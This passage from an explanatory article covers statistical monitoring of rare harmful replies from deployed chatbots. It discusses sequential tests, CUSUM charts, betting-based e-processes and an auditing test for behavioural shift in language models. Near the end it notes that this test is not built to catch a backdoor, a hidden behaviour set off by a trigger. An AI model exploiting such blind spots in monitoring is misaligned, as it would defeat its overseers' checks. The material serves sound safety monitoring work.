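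The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is real. Sexual content rose by 24% and violence by 20%, but only the rise in sexual content stands out from noise, because that category has about eight times as many events as violence. To confirm with 80% power a difference as large as the apparent 26% fall in self-harm, OpenAI would need roughly 3 million graded replies from each model.

The same problem affects how Williams and colleagues scored their forecasts. They report that their simulations predicted the right direction for 12 of the 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold. One of the 13 is a 2.5-fold fall in extremism between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, from 2.0 to 0.8 per 100,000. With 200,000 replies for each model, that is about 4 events against 2 (p = 0.34). Even with 500,000 replies each, the p-value would be 0.09. If the rate never fell, a correct prediction of its direction was luck.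 Requiring a minimum number of events as well as a minimum ratio would exclude most changes of this kind.

A small p-value rules out only sampling noise. Williams and colleagues also tracked weekly rates while a single model was in use. In the median category, the rate varied more within one deployment than between successive models, although the reverse was true for the categories with the largest variation. Updates to the model's standing instructions may cause some of the variation within deployments. A 24% rise in sexual content is therefore a real difference between the two samples, but it may be no larger than ordinary month-to-month drift. Drift and clustering make counts vary more than the Poisson formula allows, so the p-values above are, if anything, too small.

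### When the expected count is below one

Some series are so small that no choice of limit helps. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, simulated the monitoring of German hospitals, using data from Bavaria. One of their measures was how often small premature infants needed surgery for a dangerous intestinal infection, which happened in about 1.25% of cases. They took seven cases a year as typical of a small hospital. At that rate, 92% of such hospitals would have no adverse event in a year. If the odds of an event doubled, 84% would still have none, so their records would show no sign of the change.

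A hospital that raised an alarm at its first event would give a false alarm in about 8% of years and would catch the doubling in only 16%. If it waited for a second event, it would almost never give a false alarm, but it would catch the doubling only about once in 80 years. By the square-root formula, the hospital would need about 9 expected events, or 720 cases, to detect the doubling reliably, and those cases would take a century to collect.

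A developer can easily end up in the same position. If 5 in 100,000 outputs are harmful and the developer grades 1,750 replies a week in one language, the expected weekly count is about 0.09, the same as the small hospital's expected count for a year. The weekly chart for that language will show zero in most weeks whether or not the rate has doubled. Hubig and colleagues suggest pooling several years of data and investigating adverse events individually. A chatbot developer can do both by combining weeks or related languages and reading every harmful reply. However, combining weeks delays the answer, and combining languages can hide a rise confined to one of them.

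### The cost of looking every day

Every calculation so far assumes that the developer fixes the window in advance and tests once. In practice, the log grows daily, and the developer may be tempted to rerun the test each morning on everything collected since the release. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of getting at least one grows with every rerun.

Data accumulate in the same way in medical trials. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the overall chance of a false positive when two equally effective treatments are tested at the 5% level at regular intervals as patients enter the trial. Pocock notes that other kinds of data and other patterns of testing give broadly similar results.

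| Number of tests on the accumulating data | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With daily testing, a developer has about a one-in-four chance of a false alarm within three weeks of a release, and more than one in three within 100 days. The chance grows slowly because each day's test reuses nearly all of the previous day's data, so the results tend to agree. If the developer tests each day's new outputs separately, the results are independent and the chance grows much faster, to 64% after 20 days and over 99% after 100. Even with the strict weekly limit of 19 events, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year is 31%.

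Sources disagree about the false-alarm rate for five tests. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, gives about 19%, while Pocock's calculation and *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* both give 14%. In Pocock's results, 19% is the rate for ten tests. The guideline advises researchers who plan to test more than once to choose a method of adjustment in advance and write it into the trial's protocol, and this advice doesn't depend on the exact rate.

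Pocock makes each test stricter so that the chance of any false alarm in the whole trial is 5%. With five tests, each needs a p-value below 1.6%. With ten, the limit is about 1.1%, and with twenty it is 0.75%. He applied this to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, as if its investigators had planned five analyses. At the fifth, the difference in tumour shrinkage had a p-value below 5%, which would have been significant in a single planned test, but not below 1.6%. Pocock called the apparent advantage interesting but inconclusive.

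The adjustment requires investigators to choose the number of tests in advance. A trial has a planned end, but a developer may monitor a chatbot for as long as people use it. If the developer keeps testing the accumulated data at any fixed significance level, the chance of a false alarm eventually reaches 100%. For monitoring without an end date, limiting how often false alarms occur, by setting the average run length, is more useful than trying to prevent them all.

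## How do running charts raise an alarm as evidence accumulates?

A weekly limit tests each week's count separately. With a limit of 20, counts of 16, 15, 17 and 16 in successive weeks raise no alarm, although a model that still averages 10 a week has less than one chance in a thousand of producing 64 or more events in four weeks. Testing the accumulated data every day would detect this, but the false-alarm rate would grow with repeated testing, as Pocock calculated. Running charts add up the evidence from each output as it arrives and raise an alarm when the sum reaches a limit. The developer sets that limit to allow for continuous checking.

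### Wald's sequential test

The evidence here is the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the data's probability under the raised rate divided by their probability under the baseline rate. In the running example, a harmful output is twice as probable at the raised rate of 10 per 100,000 as at the baseline of 5 per 100,000, so it contributes ln 2, or 0.693. A harmless output is slightly less probable at the raised rate and contributes about −0.00005. If the outputs are independent, their contributions add.

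Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, turned this sum into a test with no fixed sample size, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). The analyst sets an upper and a lower limit and stops as soon as the sum crosses either one. Crossing the upper limit means accepting the raised rate, and crossing the lower one means accepting the baseline. If α is the tolerable chance of a false alarm and β the tolerable chance of missing a real rise, Wald's approximate limits are

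upper: ln((1 − β)/α)  lower: ln(β/(1 − α))

With α at 5% and β at 20%, as in the earlier fixed-window comparison, the limits are 2.77 and −1.56. If none of the first 31,000 graded outputs is harmful, the sum reaches the lower limit and the developer concludes that the rate has not doubled. If five of the first 13,000 are harmful, the sum reaches the upper limit and the developer concludes that the rate has doubled.

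On average, this test needs about 110,000 graded outputs if the rate has doubled and about 90,000 if it has not. The fixed window needed 180,000 for nearly the same error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis. Bartroff and Tartakovsky point out in their 2024 survey, *Beyond boundaries*, that the proof requires independent observations from the same distribution.

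An SPRT stops once it reaches a decision, but a developer who learns that the rate has not doubled still needs to watch for a later rise. Dropping the lower limit would let the test continue, but it would also delay the alarm. At the baseline rate, the sum falls by about 3.1 a week, so after 20 weeks it would stand at about −61. If the rate then doubled, the sum would take about 16 weeks to climb back to zero.

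### Page's change

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page solved this problem by never letting the sum fall below zero. The result is the CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum). Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, write it as

X_t = max(0, X_{t−1} + W_t), with X_0 = 0

where X_t is the chart's value after output t and W_t is that output's weight. The chart signals when X_t reaches the control limit h. In the Bernoulli CUSUM, which takes outputs one at a time, the weights are the log-likelihood ratios from Wald's test:

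W_t = ln(p₁/p₀) if output t is harmful
W_t = ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it is harmless

Here p₀ is the baseline and p₁ is the raised rate that the developer wants to catch.

If the chart is at zero when a harmful output arrives, it jumps to 0.693 and then falls by 0.00005 with each harmless output, returning to zero after about 13,900 of them. At the baseline rate, harmful outputs come 20,000 apart on average, which is long enough for the chart to return to zero. If the rate doubles, the average gap shrinks to 10,000, which is too short, so the chart tends to climb.

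To choose h, the developer needs the average run length, both at the baseline and after the rise. Let I₀ be the average amount by which an output lowers the running sum at the baseline (0.0000153 in the example), and I₁ the average amount by which it raises the sum after a doubling (0.0000193). The standard approximations are

average run length at the baseline ≈ (e^h − h − 1)/I₀
average run length after the rise ≈ (h − 1 + e^(−h))/I₁

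One false alarm a year means an average run length of 52 weeks, or 10.4 million graded outputs. The first formula then gives a limit of about 5.1, and the second gives an average delay of about 213,000 outputs, which is a little over a week of grading and includes about 21 harmful outputs.

These formulas ignore overshoot. Each harmful output raises the chart by 0.693 at once, so the chart is usually somewhat past the limit when it signals. An exact calculation for the example shows that a limit of 5.1 gives a false alarm only about every 66 weeks. A limit of 4.88 gives one a year, and a doubling then takes 214,000 outputs to detect. The approximate limit was therefore too high, though the approximate delay was nearly right. Reynolds and Stoumbos (1999) give a corrected approximation for the Bernoulli CUSUM that is simple enough for routine use. Steiner and colleagues instead divide the range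 from zero to the limit into about 250 steps, calculate the probability of moving from each step to every other, and solve the resulting equations for the run length.

### Weekly counts and gaps between events

Some developers will have only a total for each week, perhaps because the judge grades in batches. The same reasoning gives a chart for Poisson counts. A week with x events has a log-likelihood ratio of x · ln(λA/λ₀) − (λA − λ₀), where λ₀ is the expected count at the baseline and λA the expected count after the rise. Dividing by ln(λA/λ₀) puts the chart in units of events:

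S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k), with k = (λA − λ₀)/ln(λA/λ₀)

The reference value k is the weekly count at which the evidence favors neither rate. For 10 against 20 it is 10/0.693, or 14.4. Rounding k down to 14 keeps the chart in whole numbers. With a limit of 7, the four weeks at the start of this section take the chart to 2, 3, 6 and 8, and it signals in the fourth week. If the number of graded outputs varies, k has to vary with it, so a week with 300,000 graded outputs needs a k of 21.6.

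Limits do not carry over from one kind of chart to another. Seven events equal 4.85 on the log-likelihood scale, almost the same as the limit of 4.88 above, but the weekly chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 weeks and the output-by-output chart gives one every 52 weeks. The weekly chart is updated only at the end of each week, so it misses any brief rise above the limit that subsides before then.

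A third version works from the gaps between harmful outputs. Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM*, trace its history from a 1983 proposal by Calvin to plot the number of good items before each defective one, through to Bourke's CUSUM of those gaps in 1991. If Y_j is the number of outputs up to and including the j-th harmful one, counted from the previous harmful one, the chart is

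G_j = max(0, G_{j−1} + m − Y_j)

In the example, m, the number of harmless outputs that cancel one harmful output, is about 13,900. A gap between harmful outputs that is shorter than m raises the chart, and a longer gap lowers it. The developer has to update the chart only when a harmful output appears, which is convenient for harms so rare that most weekly counts are zero.

Saccucci and colleagues show that the gap chart and the Bernoulli CUSUM signal at the same output if they start from matching values, so several studies were wrong to report that the gap chart detects rises faster. A gap chart that starts at zero matches a Bernoulli chart that starts just under one event above zero. In their example, with a baseline of 1%, this head start shortens the average run length from 29,248.55 items to 29,148.55. The difference of 100 items is exactly the average wait for one defective item. Chang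 and Gan proved the equivalence in 2001 but concluded in the same paper that the gap chart was more sensitive, because they started both charts at zero.

The choice between these two is therefore a matter of convenience, but the choice between output-by-output and grouped charts affects performance. Reynolds and Stoumbos found that the Bernoulli CUSUM detects changes substantially faster than a limit on grouped counts, and that it also outperforms a CUSUM of grouped counts. A developer whose judge works through the log continuously should use the Bernoulli or gap version, while a developer who gets a single count a week has to use the Poisson version.

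### How much the running sum gains

The table shows the average number of weeks from the rise to an alarm under three rules for the running example, with both CUSUMs starting at zero. The rules are the weekly limit of 20, the weekly CUSUM with reference value 14 and limit 7, and the Bernoulli CUSUM designed to detect a doubling. The Bernoulli CUSUM's limit is raised to 6.57 so that its false alarms are as rare as those of the weekly limit.

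| Rate after the change | Weekly limit of 20 | Weekly CUSUM | Bernoulli CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rise (false alarms) | 290 | 370 | 290 |
| 1.25-fold | 33 | 23 | 22 |
| 1.5-fold | 8.0 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| 2-fold | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Adding up evidence across weeks helps most with small, lasting rises. The weekly CUSUM detects a 1.5-fold rise about two and a half weeks sooner than the weekly limit and gives fewer false alarms. Adding up weeks doesn't help when the rate triples, because one week is nearly always enough to detect that. The Bernoulli chart is still faster in that case only because it can signal midweek.

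The simple limit does well against large jumps because it is itself a CUSUM suited to detecting them. Saccucci and colleagues note that a rule applied to each count separately is a CUSUM with a reference value so high that nothing carries over unless the chart has already signalled. A weekly limit of 20 corresponds to a reference value between 19 and 20, which by the formula for k is the right choice for detecting a rise to somewhere between 32 and 35 events a week. A developer who uses this limit is in effect looking for a rise of more than threefold.

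### In what sense the CUSUM is the best possible chart

Shortening a chart's delay in detecting a rise makes false alarms more frequent, so any claim that a chart is optimal has to fix one and compare the other. Under Lorden's criterion, the best rule is the one with the shortest average delay in the worst case, among all rules whose average time to a false alarm is at least some set length. For a CUSUM, the worst case is a rise that begins while the chart stands at zero. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proposed simple rules that come close to the best possible when false alarms are very rare. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that Page's CUSUM rule is exactly optimal. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* extends this result to continuous-time processes, including streams of Poisson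 events.

Moustakides' proof assumes that observations are independent and that they switch suddenly from one known distribution to another. The chart in the example is therefore the fastest possible for a jump from exactly 5 to exactly 10 per 100,000, but another chart may detect other rises faster.

A chart that assumes independent observations can raise false alarms more often if each observation depends even slightly on the one before. Mousavi and Reynolds (2008), in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, calculated that for a baseline of 1 in 1,000, a correlation of only 0.05 between neighbouring observations cut the average time to a false alarm from 50,760 observations to 33,857.

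They also question the worst-case criterion, because in most applications the rise comes some time after monitoring starts, when the chart may already be part of the way up. They prefer to average the delay over the values the chart typically has at the baseline. In the running example, with one false alarm a year, this lowers the average delay for a doubling from 214,000 outputs to about 193,000. The best chart by this measure is tuned to a slightly different rise, but the difference is too small to matter in practice.

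In *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM*, Cooper and Meyn (2024) object instead to counting every early alarm as an equal failure. A driver whose engine is about to seize will be glad of a warning that comes slightly too soon. If the penalty depends on how early the alarm comes, the log-likelihood ratio is not quite the best weight, and each weight needs a small added constant that depends on how soon a change is likely. For a developer who expects a rise about once a year, the constant would be about 0.0000001 per output, which makes practically no difference because a harmless output already subtracts 0.00005.

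Using the wrong kind of weight delays detection much more. Steiner and colleagues compared a log-likelihood chart with a popular alternative that adds up observed deaths minus expected deaths. They used data from a British heart surgery centre, where 461 of 6,994 operations between 1992 and 1998 ended in death within 30 days. They set both charts to give a false alarm every 9,600 patients on average, about once in nine years. When the odds of death doubled, the log-likelihood chart took 215 patients to signal and the alternative took 485.

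### Choosing the limit

Raising the limit h greatly reduces false alarms with little added delay, because e^h dominates the formula for false alarms while the delay grows only in proportion to h. Raising the limit by 1 makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer and delays the detection of a doubling by about 52,000 outputs, or a quarter of a week. In Lorden's theory, too, the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. But the theory's leading term is a poor estimate of the delay here. Dividing the logarithm of 10.4 million by I₁ gives 837,000 outputs, about four times the true delay, because the terms the theory leaves out are large when each output carries so little evidence.

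Two common ways to limit false alarms are to set the average run length at the baseline or to set the chance of a false alarm within a fixed period, as *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* (2024) explains. The choice matters because an average of one false alarm a year still leaves a 63% chance of at least one in any given year. To bring that chance down to 5%, the developer needs an average run length of nearly 20 years and a limit of about 7.8, and a doubling then takes 1.8 weeks to detect instead of 1.1. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a program that uses simulation to find the limit that gives a hospital a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year. By default it simulates only 200 hospitals, which produces about ten false alarms at a 5% rate. That is too few to estimate the limit precisely, so a developer who copies the method should simulate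 far more.

Steiner and colleagues point out that these charts have no standard level comparable to the 5% of ordinary tests, and what counts as acceptable varies with the application. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) deliberately chose a very low limit because they judged a missed deterioration to be worse than a wasted investigation. They charted newborn babies with low Apgar scores (a quick rating of a baby's condition) at an English hospital, and designed the chart to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a low score. Among first-time mothers, the baseline rate was 0.60%. On average, a limit of 1 gave a false alarm every 1,730 deliveries and detected the rise after 710. A limit of 1.5 would have given a false alarm every 4,420 deliveries but taken 1,300 to detect the rise.

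The chart signalled twice in the 1,966 first-time deliveries in the 2005 records. Chance alone would produce about one alarm in that many deliveries. This group had 16 low scores that year, against about 12 expected. These results are weak evidence of a real rise, and an alarm limit this low makes sense only where checking an alarm takes little effort.

The limit also depends on how rare the harm is. A harm ten times rarer than the one in the example has a baseline of one event a week. If the developer again accepts one false alarm a year, the limit falls to about 2.8, because a year now contains only 52 baseline events in which chance can push the chart upward. The chart then takes about 5.3 weeks, or 11 harmful outputs, to detect a doubling.

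After a new release or an attempted repair, the developer has more reason than usual to suspect that the rate is too high. The chart can then start partway to its alarm limit, which statisticians call a head start. Saccucci and colleagues recommend starting at half the limit, and report that the chemical company DuPont used head starts in more than 100,000 CUSUMs a day. In the running example, where the limit is 4.88, starting at 2.44 cuts the average delay in detecting a rise already present at the start from 214,000 outputs to 135,000. It shortens the average time to the first false alarm only from 52 weeks to 49. The benefit lasts until the chart first returns to zero, so a head start helps detect a bad release but not a rise that begins months later.

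### Choosing the size of rise

Mousavi and Reynolds explain that setting the raised rate p₁ close to the baseline makes the chart sensitive to small rises, while setting it higher makes the chart sensitive to large ones. The developer can choose p₁ by deciding what size of rise is worth catching quickly, without having to guess how large a future rise will be.

Setting p₁ somewhat low speeds up the detection of small rises and only slightly delays the detection of large ones. Suppose the developer in the example sets p₁ at 7.5 per 100,000 instead of 10 and keeps false alarms at one every 290 weeks. The chart then detects a 1.25-fold rise in 14 weeks instead of 22, and a 1.5-fold rise in 4.3 weeks instead of 5.2. A doubling takes 1.7 weeks instead of 1.5. For a harm that persists until someone notices it, the lower setting looks better, provided that the developer would act on a rise of 25%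 or 50%. If ordinary drift moves the rate that much from month to month, the chart will keep signalling real changes that nobody intends to act on.

### When the baseline is wrong

All these calculations assume the baseline is known. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, call this an idealisation and cite earlier work showing that a misjudged baseline can significantly affect a chart's performance. The table shows how much this matters in the running example when the developer believes the baseline is 5 per 100,000 and uses the chart with a limit of 4.88, but the true baseline is different.

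| True baseline per 100,000 | Average weeks to a false alarm | Average weeks to detect a doubling of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 420 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 52 | 1.1 |
| 5.5 | 23 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 12 | 0.7 |

If the developer sets the baseline too low, the chart gives more false alarms. When the true rate is 10% above the baseline, the time between false alarms falls by more than half, and when it is 20% above, a chart designed to give one false alarm a year gives one a quarter. If the developer sets the baseline too high, the chart almost never gives a false alarm, but it takes more than twice as long to detect a doubling of the rate. The second error is more dangerous because a chart that raises no alarms gives nobody a reason to check the baseline.

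Errors of this size are easy to make. A baseline estimated from ten steady weeks has a standard error of about 10%, and reducing that to 5% takes forty weeks, by which time the model has probably changed. Sibanda and Sibanda estimated their baseline from four years of records, but only about 66 of some 15,000 deliveries (0.44%) had low scores, which gives a standard error of 12%.

Steiner and colleagues warn that a hospital chart that re-estimates its baseline as new data come in can miss small gradual changes, because the baseline rises along with the rate. If a model's harm rate rises by 3% a month, it will be 43% higher after a year but never far above its recent level. Steiner and colleagues also suggest running a second CUSUM to detect a fall in the rate. If it signals, either the model has improved or the baseline was too high from the start. In both cases, the developer should re-estimate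 the baseline so that the upward chart regains its sensitivity.

Ross and colleagues' method needs no baseline. Each time an observation arrives, it splits the record at every possible point and compares the two parts with Fisher's exact test. Like the conditional test for two counts, Fisher's test takes the total number of events as given. The method raises an alarm if the split with the strongest evidence of a change passes a threshold. In simulations, it performed about as well as a CUSUM given the exact rates before and after the change.

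The method needs recalibrating for harms as rare as those in the example. Ross and colleagues found their thresholds by simulating streams in which half of all observations were events, and the resulting chart gives fewer false alarms as events become rarer. A chart designed to give a false alarm every 500 observations gave one only about every 1,000 when the event rate was 1%, and a lower false alarm rate normally also means slower detection. The simulated streams were also only 2,000 observations long, so at a rate of 5 per 100,000 each would contain 0.1 harmful outputs on average.

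*Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution* (Mei, 2006) reverses the usual design problem. The analyst first sets an acceptable detection delay for a given raised rate, then looks for the rule that makes false alarms as infrequent as possible. This suits a developer who does not know the normal rate of harmful replies but has decided that a rate of 10 per 100,000 must be detected within two weeks.

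## Can the evidence be checked at any time without inflating false alarms?

A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model hasn't changed, because its limit sets only the average time between false alarms. A developer may want the stronger guarantee that an unchanged model will probably never trigger an alarm, however often anyone checks the data. Pocock's stricter significance levels provide this guarantee for a planned number of tests, and methods based on betting provide it for an unlimited number.

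### The bettor's capital

Imagine a bettor who starts with a capital of 1 and bets every week that the harm rate has doubled. The odds are fair if the rate is still at the baseline, so in that case the bettor can't expect to gain. In the running example, a week with x harmful outputs multiplies the capital by

2^x · e^(−10)

This is the week's likelihood ratio, whose logarithm the CUSUM chart adds up. A week with 20 events, typical after the rate doubles, multiplies the capital by about 48. A normal week with 10 events multiplies it by about 0.05. At the baseline rate, the bettor loses in about 92% of weeks, but the multiplier averages exactly 1 because a few weeks with very high counts make up for the losses.

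In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved that capital of this kind has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. So if the developer raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm over the model's whole lifetime is at most 5%. This limit holds whether the developer checks after every output or once a month. If the rate has already doubled when monitoring starts, checking after every output will trigger an alarm in a little under a week on average.

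Statisticians call this kind of capital an e-process. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) defines it as a sequence of non-negative numbers whose expected value, whenever the analyst chooses to stop, is at most 1 under every distribution that counts as normal. In the example, every rate up to 5 per 100,000 can count as normal. At 4 per 100,000 the weekly multiplier averages 0.14, so the 5% guarantee still holds. It also holds if the rate changes from week to week or the outputs are not independent, provided that each output's chance of being harmful, given everything before it, never exceeds the baseline.

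That condition fails if the developer sets the baseline too low. If the model's normal rate is 5.5 per 100,000, the upper bound on the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 11%, and at 6 per 100,000 it rises to about 21%. The condition also fails if one harmful reply makes the next more likely, as in a long conversation that has already gone wrong.

A bet on a doubling is also poor at detecting smaller rises, because the capital tends to shrink unless the weekly count averages more than 14.4. If the rate rises by only 25%, the capital has at most about a 30% chance of ever reaching 20. The bettor can instead split the starting capital among several bets, for example on rises of 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 times. Shin and colleagues use such mixtures when the size of the change is unknown. With four equal shares, the total is always at least a quarter of what the bettor would have had by putting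 all the starting capital on the best of the four bets. Splitting therefore delays the detection of a doubling by at most about a third of a week, compared with betting only on a doubling.

### Confidence sequences

The same idea gives a running estimate of the rate. For each possible rate, imagine a bettor who bets that the rate is wrong. At any moment, the rates whose bettors have less than 20 times their starting money form a range, and the chance that this range ever excludes the true rate is at most 5%. These ranges are called a 95% confidence sequence. With an ordinary 95% interval, the 5% limit holds only at a single moment that the analyst chose in advance.

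Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary intervals. If the developer finds 100 harmful outputs in ten weeks, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 4.1 to 6.1 per 100,000. A confidence sequence built from bets centred on 5 per 100,000, with a standard deviation of 1.6, runs from 3.7 to 6.6.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) proposes this approach for models already in use, with an alarm meant to ignore harmless changes in the data. Before deployment, the developer uses labelled examples to calculate an upper bound on the model's error rate. After deployment, the developer updates a lower bound as labels arrive, and raises an alarm when it exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The tolerance can be a fixed amount or a percentage of the original rate. A percentage suits rare harms better and lets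 the developer ignore ordinary drift of, say, 25%.

If the error rate changes over time, their lower bound applies to the average rate since monitoring began, which responds slowly after a long quiet period. If the rate in the running example doubles after a normal year, that average takes another full year to rise 50% above the baseline.

### What a quiet year does to the capital

The bettor's capital has the same weakness, because its logarithm is the running sum from Wald's test without a lower limit. After a normal year, that logarithm is about −160. If the rate then doubles, the alarm takes about 42 weeks to go off, and by then the graded sample contains about 420 extra harmful replies.

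Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, ran 100,000 simulations of a bettor over a million observations in which nothing changed. The median final capital was 10^−1720. The expected capital was still 1, but the runs that would bring the average up to 1 are so rare that none appeared. When the researchers stored the capital itself instead of its logarithm, it fell below the smallest number the computer could represent, and the chart went wrong from shortly before the 200,000th observation.

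### Restarting the bets

The remedy is to add a new bettor at every step, with a capital of 1 and no old losses. One of them will have started just before the rise. Shin and colleagues call the combined capital an e-detector, and they combine it in two ways. If L_n is the multiplier at step n and M_n is the combined capital, the rules are

CUSUM version: M_n = L_n · max(M_{n−1}, 1)
Shiryaev–Roberts version: M_n = L_n · (M_{n−1} + 1)

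The first tracks the capital of the richest bettor, and its logarithm is essentially Page's chart. The second adds up all the bettors' capital. With either, an alarm at 1/α guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α steps. The developer needs no simulation to set the limit, and the guarantee doesn't require independent observations or a known distribution. Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, which they said would be difficult to model directly. Their chart detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

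If the developer adds a bettor each week and sets the limit at 52, false alarms come at least a year apart on average. The Shiryaev–Roberts version then detects a doubling in about 1.7 weeks, no matter how long the quiet period before it lasted. Its false alarms actually come roughly six years apart, because a single weekly count often carries the bettors' total wealth far past the limit.

The CUSUM version can be much more conservative. For one false alarm a year with output-by-output checks, the guaranteed limit is 10.4 million, or 16.2 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 4.88 on that scale from the exact calculation for known rates. With the guaranteed limit, the chart would take about four weeks to detect a doubling, rather than 1.1 weeks. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version when nobody can calculate an exact limit. When the baseline is well known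 and the outputs are close to independent, an ordinary CUSUM with a calculated limit is just as good.

Confidence sequences can also be restarted. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a separate test at every time point and raising an alarm as soon as any of them signals. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a related method that, on average, detects larger rises in the error rate sooner.

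### A bounded chance or a bounded frequency of false alarms

Restarting gives up the lifetime guarantee and, like a CUSUM, limits only how often false alarms happen. Shin and colleagues argue for this approach and call the lifetime guarantee much more stringent. Restarts can keep the guarantee if later bettors start with less money, so that the starting money totals at most 1. The delay then grows without limit, with the logarithm of the time since monitoring began.

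In the running example, this growth is slow. Suppose the bettor who starts in week j receives 0.61/j², which adds up to 1 over all weeks. With an alarm at 20, the lifetime chance of a false alarm is again at most 5%. A doubling takes about three weeks to detect after one quiet year and about four weeks after ten. A developer could reasonably accept that delay if an alarm meant withdrawing a product.

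The other proposals favour different guarantees. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their main test around the lifetime guarantee. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, a monitoring method for deployed models, call that guarantee possibly "overly strong", especially for a system monitored for a set period, and offer restarts as an alternative. Vovk and colleagues propose one schedule of each kind for deciding when to retrain a model. The first fixes the average time between false alarms at about a million observations, but the actual times vary widely, and in simulations a quarter of them were under 320,000. The second keeps the chance of a false alarm below 3% over a planned lifespan, which suits an organisation that has to schedule retraining in advance.

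For open-ended monitoring, a limit on how often false alarms occur remains the better default. The lifetime guarantee fits a question that will eventually be closed, such as whether a new version is more harmful than the old one.

### Have these methods been tested on rare harms?

Xie argues that language models need sequential monitoring because people use them repeatedly and each reply can influence the next request. Analysts should therefore study whole interactions instead of isolated replies, and use guarantees that still hold under repeated checking. Many existing guarantees assume that the order of the data doesn't matter, which is hard to defend when users adapt to earlier replies and developers update the model. Xie adds that an alarm may mean suspending older guarantees about the system's accuracy until they are rebuilt. The article is a position piece and reports no experiments.

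These methods need far more outputs when the failure is rare. If the baseline is 10% and the rate doubles, each output adds an average of 0.044 to the logarithm of the capital, and the capital reaches 20 after about 70 outputs. If the baseline is 5 per 100,000 and the rate doubles, each output adds an average of 0.000019, and reaching 20 takes about 155,000 outputs.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their method on image classifiers. In one experiment, the model gave a set of possible labels for each picture and was allowed to miss the right one up to 10% of the time. That 10% limit is 2,000 times the baseline in the running example. They treated an increase of five percentage points as harmful, and only the thickest artificial fog consistently raised the alarm. In their simulations, 1,000 labelled examples from before deployment gave a margin of uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points on the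 original error rate, 500 times the running example's baseline.

Prinster and colleagues tested their method at similar failure rates, on models that predicted quantities such as medical spending and bicycle rentals, with ranges designed to contain the true value 90% of the time. The method bets on how unusual each new observation looks compared with earlier ones, and it adjusts to mild changes in the inputs so that they don't trigger an alarm. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, it took 116 to 190 observations on average to signal, with a lifetime false-alarm chance of 1%. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method took 537 to 803. Prinster and colleagues' method was probably faster partly because it uses the size of each error instead of only whether the range missed. A yes-or-no harm label doesn't include that information. Prinster and colleagues have also corrected a theorem that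 omitted a necessary condition, though they say this does not affect their experiments.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025) describe the test closest to the developer's problem in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They gave the same prompts to an original model and a possibly altered one, and an automatic tool scored both answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. A small neural network, trained only on earlier batches, set the bets on the difference between the scores. If the capital from these bets reached 20, they concluded that the model had changed. They could also set a tolerance to ignore small differences.

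To create altered models, the researchers trained three open models on unsafe answers and saved ten versions of each during training. For the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original, the test detected the change within 2,000 prompts in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. When nothing had changed, it raised at most one false alarm in 24 runs per model, a rate below 5%. With so few runs, the mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence than the experiment.

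We can learn little about rare harms from these results. In one set of Llama 3 variants, the average toxicity score, which estimates the share of readers who would find a text toxic, ranged from about 0.07 to 0.11. Nearly every answer therefore gave the bettor some information. Suppose instead that the old model's answers are harmful 5 times in 100,000 and the new model's 10 times. Nearly all prompts would produce two harmless answers and leave the capital unchanged. Even with the best bet of this kind, the test would need about 350,000 prompts on average, each answered by both models. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their test to detect highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off).

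All these methods need a label or score for each output they use, though *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes a version that works with fewer human labels.

### Judging a single output as it unfolds

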